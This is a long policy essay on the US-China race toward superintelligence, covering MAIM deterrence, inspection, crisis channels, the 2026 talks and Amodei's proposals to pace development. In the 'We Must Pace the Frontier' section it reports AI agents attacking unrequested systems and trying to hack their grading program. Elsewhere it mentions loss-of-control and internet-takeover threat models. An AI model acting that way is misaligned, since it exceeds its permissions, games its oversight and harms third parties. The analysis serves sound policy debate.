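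History mostly supports these doubts. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but let China test a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, however, the United States accepted a real danger of nuclear war rather than leave Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

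A deliberate strike on American data centres still seems unlikely while that evidence is missing, but a war that begins somewhere else seems more plausible. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island, so a race gives the United States and China another reason to fight over it. If either government feared, even wrongly, that AI could soon disarm it, it might also be quicker to use its weapons in any crisis.

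### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals should agree not to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from similar premises but conclude that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means that could range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Rivals have a motive because the country could endanger everyone if it loses control of its AI, or dominate everyone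 if it keeps control. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter countries from making the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, though they expect that maintaining the balance will take care. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. MAIM is one part of a larger strategy, in which countries also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and compete hard in chips, weapons and the economy, but stop short of a bid for domination.

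The comparison with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part. Under mutual assured destruction, a country strikes back after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, against a project that looks much like an ordinary AI company. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, couldn't be certain whether the company's models had crossed its threshold for accelerating research. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a vaguer threshold with much less access.

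The punishment for racing is also milder than the punishment for starting a nuclear war, since a country that races can expect to lose some computers and time rather than its cities. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. If winning the race would bring world domination, a government might accept several such setbacks. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something much worse, which would carry the same risk of war that makes preventive attacks unattractive.

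Several specialists have raised such doubts. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr discussed the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate but rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

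Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A company may hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that a foreign government has threatened to disrupt, even if the threat is only half credible. This argument is reasonable for deliberate, visible bids for dominance, but it is less reassuring about laboratories that could drift towards superintelligence through a series of commercial releases, none of which looks like such a bid.

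### Whether China is racing

All of this depends on what China's leaders believe. The country's official plans are ambitious, but they don't describe a race to superintelligence. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest between countries would probably care less about how widely existing AI was used.

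China also isn't spending like a country that thinks its survival depends on being first. A state-backed AI fund set up in January 2025 had about $8 billion. The following month Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon alone invested more than $100 billion in 2025, though some of that went on warehouses. This evidence is less clear, because China's low spending could partly reflect American export controls, which limit the chips it can buy, rather than low ambition.

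Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has also named AGI as his aim. These statements resemble what American executives say to investors and recruits. They are good evidence about the companies but weaker evidence about the Chinese state, which has a great deal of power over both companies and hasn't visibly organised them into a single project.

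Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied how the idea of a race spread, goes further. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On his account, some of these actors believe the story, others may be exaggerating it because they gain from it, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race. For example, the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, and Chinese companies have given away the weights of many of their best models.

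A country seeking an exclusive lead would not normally give its models away, but a country that is behind has reason to, because free models win customers and reduce the leader's profits. China could stop releasing them if it caught up. If Beijing were racing, it might also keep quiet about it. The evidence is therefore stronger against an open, all-out national effort than against a smaller or secret one.

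In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A single essay doesn't amount to a policy, but this one suggests that people close to the leadership now take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, which makes it harder to argue that China hasn't noticed.

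A rival government that fears losing control has more reason to accept mutual restraint, which is good for the United States. But it also has more reason to fear an American lead, and Katzke and Futerman's argument about war applies more directly to it than to a government that sees AI as better factory software.

### How talk of racing can start a race

Even if China isn't racing, Rendall and colleagues warn, it may feel compelled to start if the idea that there is a race spreads. In the earlier example of the trust dilemma, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, each side should hold back if it was at least 44 per cent sure that the other would. Suppose China is at first 60 per cent sure that America will hold back. Then a congressional commission recommends a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as one did in 2024, and a president declares that whoever wins superintelligence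 wins. If China's confidence falls to 40 per cent, it should build, even though no American laboratory has changed what it is doing. American officials can then point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right about the race.

Talk can also change what the rival thinks is at stake. A Chinese official who regarded AI as an industrial tool might reconsider after hearing for two years that it will decide who runs the world. He would then see a bigger prize in winning, and might fear losing more, but he would have learned nothing new about the chance of disaster.

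The effect of American talk on China is limited. Chinese leaders presumably know that American politicians exaggerate, and they can watch what the United States builds and which chips it withholds. Chinese companies would also want better models whatever anyone in Washington said. Talk probably matters most when the other evidence is ambiguous, as it is now. A government that would prefer mutual restraint therefore works against its own interests when it boasts about the race. It gains little from boasting beyond applause at home, so this is one of the easiest risks to avoid.

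### Limits that both sides can check

Someone convinced that superintelligence is coming and that the winner could dominate has alternatives to an all-out race. The most ambitious is a treaty not to build it, or not to build it yet, with enough inspection for each side to trust the other. Katzke and Futerman favour such a treaty and argue that it would be easier than most arms control.

Arms inspections are usually difficult because they have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the country being inspected. Katzke and Futerman take this idea from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. The problem is mildest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and has little to do with the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence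 might meet both, because building it would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because nobody depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. Governments could also use outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips, and keep the largest training centres away from military computers.

Inspections don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a government starts out 50 per cent sure that its rival is complying. If an inspection that catches 80 per cent of violations and never raises a false alarm finds nothing, the government should then be about 83 per cent sure.

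That is more than enough when the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and the government needs to be only 44 per cent sure. When the chance is 11 per cent, the government has to be 90 per cent sure, so inspection would have to catch about 89 per cent of violations. Katzke and Futerman are right that imperfect inspection can be good enough, but only if both governments believe the danger is well above the level at which building alone becomes attractive. RAND's game theorists were less optimistic about those beliefs, and their model suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

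The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out has also become less convincing since 2024. Companies now run enormous data centres for paying customers. If AI does much of the research on the next AI, some of the most important work will be running existing models, and an inspector who sees the building can't tell whether those models are answering customers or designing their successors. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A treaty might therefore provide a delay of some years rather than a permanent solution, but even a few years would be a far longer delay than either side could safely take alone.

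Some supporters of a ban would bomb data centres that broke it. Katzke and Futerman don't think a treaty would need this, because a country that trusted its rivals to comply would have no wish to cheat, and would remember why it signed if it faced the prospect of a war. This holds only while the governments agree about the danger, since a new leader who thought disaster was unlikely would see breaking the treaty as an opportunity.

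### Making defeat less terrible

A country can also try to make sure that it would survive coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for the United States. Mueller also co-wrote RAND's commentary on MAIM. The strategy aims to get the country through the transition to AGI without a strategic catastrophe, whatever course AI takes, and to leave its leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

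In practice, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new military abilities that rivals might get from AI. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, the best known of which was the missile submarine. Once each side had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, neither had to win every technical contest or fire first in a crisis.

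Such protection is attractive because it directly reduces the prize. If a rival's win harms the United States less, the United States has less reason to cut corners to prevent it. If China has similar protection, it has less reason to attack an American project, as in the example with a loss of 150. Neither effect requires trust or inspections, and a government can begin on its own.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a related RAND paper, argues that resilience is also a way to compete. It compares AI competition to a marathon as well as a sprint, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 100 and loses 40 to accidents ends up behind one that gains 80 and loses 10.

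Making the AI industry resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller want, conflicts with MAIM, though, because Hendrycks and colleagues rely on data centres being easy to sabotage. If a country hardens its own industry, a rival relying on MAIM may think that country is preparing to build superintelligence without fear of interference.

The larger doubt is whether anyone could ride out a true superintelligence. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, defence has a good chance and Rideout is probably the best value of all these options, but if Aschenbrenner is right, a country could spend a fortune on defences that fail within days. Rideout also does little about loss of control, since a country could be well protected against a rival's AI and still lose control of its own. It fits best with levels 3 and 4 when progress is gradual enough for defences to keep up. A believer who expects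 a very fast intelligence explosion would also need a way to slow it down.

### Crisis channels and the talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have chosen the least demanding option, which is to keep competing while trying to stop accidents from turning into a war. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

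The two governments described their talks differently. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". More seriously, Berkowitz found it unclear what would count as an incident. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

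In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This may be the most useful item on the list, because better testing lowers the chance of disaster whoever wins, and neither side has to slow down or reveal how its models work.

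Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rendall and colleagues worry that a race could tempt governments to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and a firm rule would remove that danger. Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the new understanding would cover many more operations.

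It isn't yet a firm rule. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check. The word "involved" also covers both a general who approves a list of targets in the morning and a soldier who approves each shot.

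None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI or how powerful it becomes. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced "joint guardrails". He had told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation" of the technology.

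Crisis channels are still worth having because they can correct false alarms, which are likely when each side finds the other's progress hard to judge. They work less well when a government has something to hide. It might warn its rival about a rogue agent that had escaped onto the internet, but it would be much less willing to report that its best model had begun to improve itself, which is the news a frightened rival would most want.

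Channels can also fail when governments need them most. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the United States and China agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree with one another, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official in the title, also denied that the United States wanted to change China's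 regime, but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. A Chinese leader who expects superintelligence to be decisive would find little reassurance in that denial if the balance kept shifting, and would have to judge it by what American laboratories did next.

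## Testing the argument as politicians and companies use it

Politicians and executives who argue for racing usually state the conclusion, describe China in frightening terms, and leave the listener to supply the premises. Five questions help identify those premises.

1. What level of AI does the speaker assume when describing the prize?
2. Does the speaker assume the same level when describing the dangers?
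3. What would count as winning?
4. How much would going faster change the odds of winning?
5. What alternatives did the speaker compare with racing?

The most common mistake is to assume superintelligence when estimating the prize and an ordinary technology when estimating the risk. In an earlier example, a country valued its own safe win at 100, a rival's at −900 and a disaster at −1,000, and its break-even risk was 30 per cent. Suppose its leaders still value a rival's win at −900, which makes sense only if AI could impose a permanent tyranny, but value a disaster at −20, which assumes that AI could cause nothing worse than some expensive accidents. Racing then looks better than caution at any level of risk, even if racing is certain to end in disaster.

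People who fear AI can make the opposite mistake. They may count human extinction among the dangers but treat a Chinese victory in the race as only a matter of lost exports.

### Statements from Washington

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious official proposal. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to AGI and acquire it. It described AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which puts the prize at level 3 or above. It also proposed long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and priority access to supplies, but it set no conditions for keeping the AGI under control, which is a serious omission if the AGI can outthink everyone.

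The commission also didn't explain what would happen once the United States had AGI. Having a weapon first doesn't guarantee dominance over a rival, as the American nuclear monopoly showed. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on speed. In 1942 no company was building an atomic bomb, so the government programme got one built much sooner. The project cost about $2 billion, or some $30 billion in today's money, much less than Amazon alone invested in 2025. Federal money might still help, for example by paying for more power stations, but companies are already making a huge effort without it.

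The White House plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", sounds just as ambitious but offers only a level 2 prize. In its preface Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, three of Trump's senior advisers, call it "our roadmap to victory". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Yet the plan promises only that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for AI and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

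The plan does better on the second question than its title suggests. It recommends testing models for dangerous abilities and researching how they work and how to control them, which is a fairly sensible response to a level 2 technology with some harmful uses. Its weak point is the idea of winning. The plan encourages companies to release open-weight models and to export American AI. Both policies would be strange for a government that expected an exclusive lead to decide everything, but they make sense if the aim is for other countries to build on American technology. No country wins that contest permanently, so it can't justify much extra danger.

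Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was more open about the trade-off. In January 2026 he ordered the military to put AI into many of its systems, arguing that "speed wins", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article from the legal website Lawfare reposted by Homeland Security Newswire, quotes the order and adds in brackets that he meant alignment "between humans and AI". He probably did, though officials also use the word for agreement among departments.

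At level 2, Hegseth could well be right. An army may reasonably accept a translation tool that makes mistakes, or a drone that sometimes misses, if the enemy has better ones. With superintelligence, though, imperfect alignment could mean losing control of the army. His sentence doesn't limit how capable the AI is, so an official could quote it about either kind. It also concerns using AI, not building it. The US military takes so long to certify new models that it could adopt AI much faster without anyone training a more dangerous model, and it could move quickly on logistics while taking more care over weapons.

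Thiessen (2026) took the argument to level 4 in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column in The Washington Post on 17 September 2026. He wrote that the real threat to humanity was that Americans would panic, slow AI development and lose to China. He relied on Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Brose argued that the United States could always catch up in missiles during the Cold War by building them faster, but that better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind may lose "a lead that is never recoverable".

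Brose's claim depends on an intelligence explosion, and even if one happens, the claim is too strong. A gap that widens while progress accelerates can close again once progress levels off, and a follower can steal or copy what it can't invent. But if he is right, AI that improves too fast for a rival country to catch up will probably also improve too fast for its makers to check. Thiessen treats this speed as a reason to fear China, but it is at least as good a reason to fear the AI. Brose wants to be "as careful about it as humanly possible", but he adds that "we cannot slow down", which rules out many ways to be careful.

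The claim that a lost lead can never be recovered is also awkward for anyone who thinks America is ahead, because it would mean that China should be desperate. The United States would only have to stay in front, and how much it could slow down would depend on the size of its lead. The column's subheading warned against a "nuclear-style freeze", but Dario Amodei had proposed something much milder five days earlier.

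### How Dario Amodei changed his policy

Amodei has believed for years that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he has drawn different conclusions from this over time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises what he called an entente strategy, which he proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. Allied countries would develop AI quickly and keep the best chips from their rivals. They would offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military. After models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American ones in January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made controls on chip exports "even more existentially important".

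Amodei turned to the dangers in "The Adolescence of Technology", a warning of some 20,000 words published on 26 January 2026. He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He disliked the quasi-religious tone of some earlier warnings, but thought that people who now talked mainly about AI's opportunities were ignoring real threats. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) valued the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

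Anthropic still wanted democracies to have a bigger lead over China. Its paper of 14 May described two versions of 2028, one in which democracies were far ahead and one in which China was close to the frontier, and urged policymakers to "lock in" the first. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticized the company for being more confident in its views about China than the facts justified. The two scenarios also offer a narrow choice, because they differ mainly in how far ahead the democracies are.

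In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. Amodei also imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on weapons research and another 10 million on making drones. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. So his estimates of the prize and the danger were both very high, but he was not yet asking anyone to slow down.

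Amodei asked for that on 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

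He had also changed his mind about what a delay could achieve. He argued that models in 2023 were so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought current models were far more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier formula, he had raised his estimates of the chance of disaster and of how much caution would lower it. He had not changed his view of a Chinese victory. Bauschard notes that Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

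Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

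Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. This contradiction is common in such arguments, but Amodei mostly avoids it in the passage that Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies. He is considering two outcomes of the same powerful technology. He is less convincing when he describes American companies as "carefully preventing" those risks, because the same essay reports serious failures at OpenAI and milder ones across the industry.

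A bigger difficulty is that Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the American lead over China is only about eight months. Most of the safety he hopes for therefore depends on his third step, an understanding with China, or on lengthening the lead.

### Trump's answer

Amodei's competitors quickly backed him. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". Folha de Pernambuco's *Trump denuncia suposta 'conspiração doentia' contra a inteligência artificial* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed Amodei. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had separately asked the US government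 to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

Some of this support was limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reduce the danger of an intelligence explosion, which would happen inside a laboratory. Senator Bernie Sanders thought even Amodei's proposal was too weak, saying that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes".

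Trump answered on 14 September in a series of Truth Social posts. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, that only China was happy about it, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026), he also said the winner of the race would ultimately control the world economy. Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quotes him saying the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

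These posts are perhaps the clearest example of the common fault. The prize they describe, control of the world economy, would take something like superintelligence to win, but the remedy they propose, criminal law, is meant for ordinary corporate misconduct. A prosecutor can punish a company that sells a dangerous product, but could do nothing about an AI that had already escaped everyone's control. Trump also says that the United States is leading "by a lot". If so, moving faster would have less effect on who wins, and the country could be more cautious than in a close race.

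The Chinese government didn't welcome the call for a slowdown either. A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times criticised Amodei for turning safety into a contest between nations. This reaction is understandable, since his plan would slow American companies only to the extent that they kept their lead.

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of checks. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee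 oversee the results. The accord says governments might later turn these steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) notes that nobody can enforce it. Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start" and that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord covers much of Amodei's first step, but its four layers govern how companies check their models, not how fast they improve them.

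Events at OpenAI that week gave reasons both to trust and to doubt this kind of self-policing. On 28 September the company held back a new model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed internal safety tests. The next day, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

### One belief, several policies

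Thiessen, Amodei and the people who want to ban superintelligence all expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful. They disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to control it, and whether the leading country has that long.

| Policy | Who favours it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Don't slow down | Thiessen and Brose | A lost lead can't be recovered, and care is possible at full speed |
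| Build a lead, then spend it on safety | Aschenbrenner | Months of work at the critical moment could be enough |
| Slow down by as much as the lead allows | Amodei | An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk |
| Pause, then negotiate with China | The AI Futures Project | Safety needs many years, and China might agree to a deal |
| Ban superintelligence | Yudkowsky and Soares, among others | With present methods, whoever builds it will lose control of it |

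Aschenbrenner's position is closer to Amodei's than their rhetoric suggests. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because the greatest danger comes when democracies and dictatorships rush through an intelligence explosion with neither clearly ahead. Both men want a lead partly so that someone has time to be careful, and Amodei thinks it is now time to use the lead that way.

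On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would stop a company from using a much stronger new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

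The AI Futures Project thinks this isn't nearly enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China were determined to race regardless, even he would resume development, as slowly as the United States could without losing.

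Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. It also delayed one training run by six weeks while continuing its other research, which gained only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the voluntary measures so far have reduced Anthropic's lead only slightly and improved safety about as little.

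How much a larger slowdown would shrink the American lead depends on how much China relies on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which past trends suggest would give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so on those trends each doubling adds about three months. An American laboratory that gave up half its computing power would then lose roughly half its present lead.

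Delaying a model's release might reduce the American lead even less, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy it. If copying saves them six months and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. These figures depend on scarce evidence about copying. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data that copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and if that lasts, delaying releases would slow China less. Still, the estimates are evidence against the assumption that each month of American caution gains China a month.

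Supporters of a ban don't need to settle how far ahead America is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so everyone would die whichever country won the race. Suppose the chance of disaster is 95 per cent. For the country that fears permanent tyranny, racing raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but this matters only in the 5 per cent of cases without a disaster. Racing is therefore the worse choice if it adds even 1.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

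Supporting a ban doesn't require quite such a bleak view. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Someone who put the danger at 20 per cent could sign that. They would still need to explain what happens if China doesn't join, since a ban in one country would let the other build superintelligence first.

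Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a good way to test how much someone's opposition to a pause depends on the rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Someone who answers yes is in a trust dilemma, and better inspections could change their policy. Someone who answers no wants the technology for its own sake, and China is not their main reason for going on. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would answer no, and finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely.

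### Who gains from the race

Companies have often mentioned China when they wanted something from Washington. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. According to Transformer, he had taken a much-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, while courting the Chinese government. Lobbyists later used the race to argue for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with advertisements that warned "we can't let China get the upper hand".

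Others who make the argument sell or invest in what a country would need to win the race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says America must dominate in AI, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Shortly after publishing Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, finds that the race is used to argue against antitrust and privacy rules and for government support for AI.

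The argument may be right even if the people making it profit from it. The way to find out is to examine its claims, such as whether a lead would last and how bad a Chinese victory would be. Aschenbrenner's investments could equally be a sign that he believes what he says.

When someone has a motive to make a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing to superintelligence. A defence contractor is certain to warn you if it is, but has an 80 per cent chance of warning you even if it isn't. After the warning, you should raise your estimate only to about 56 per cent. Motives also affect which arguments people hear, since a company will pay to publicise the ones that help it. So a listener should discount slogans and look for arguments that nobody is paying to spread.

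The same caution applies to calls for safety, since nearly everyone in the debate has a motive that could be questioned, and a motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Mint reports that PitchBook, an investment analysis firm, describes the AI companies' appeals for safety as "tactical market strategies" and argues that compulsory audits could keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic made its call shortly before it planned to sell shares. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic.

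People use the race to support incompatible policies. Amodei says that to win, America must stop selling advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has argued that selling them helps America win by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. At least one of these policies would help China, so we can't choose between them by pointing to the importance of the race. Each side needs evidence about what the sales would do.

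### Whether there is a race at all

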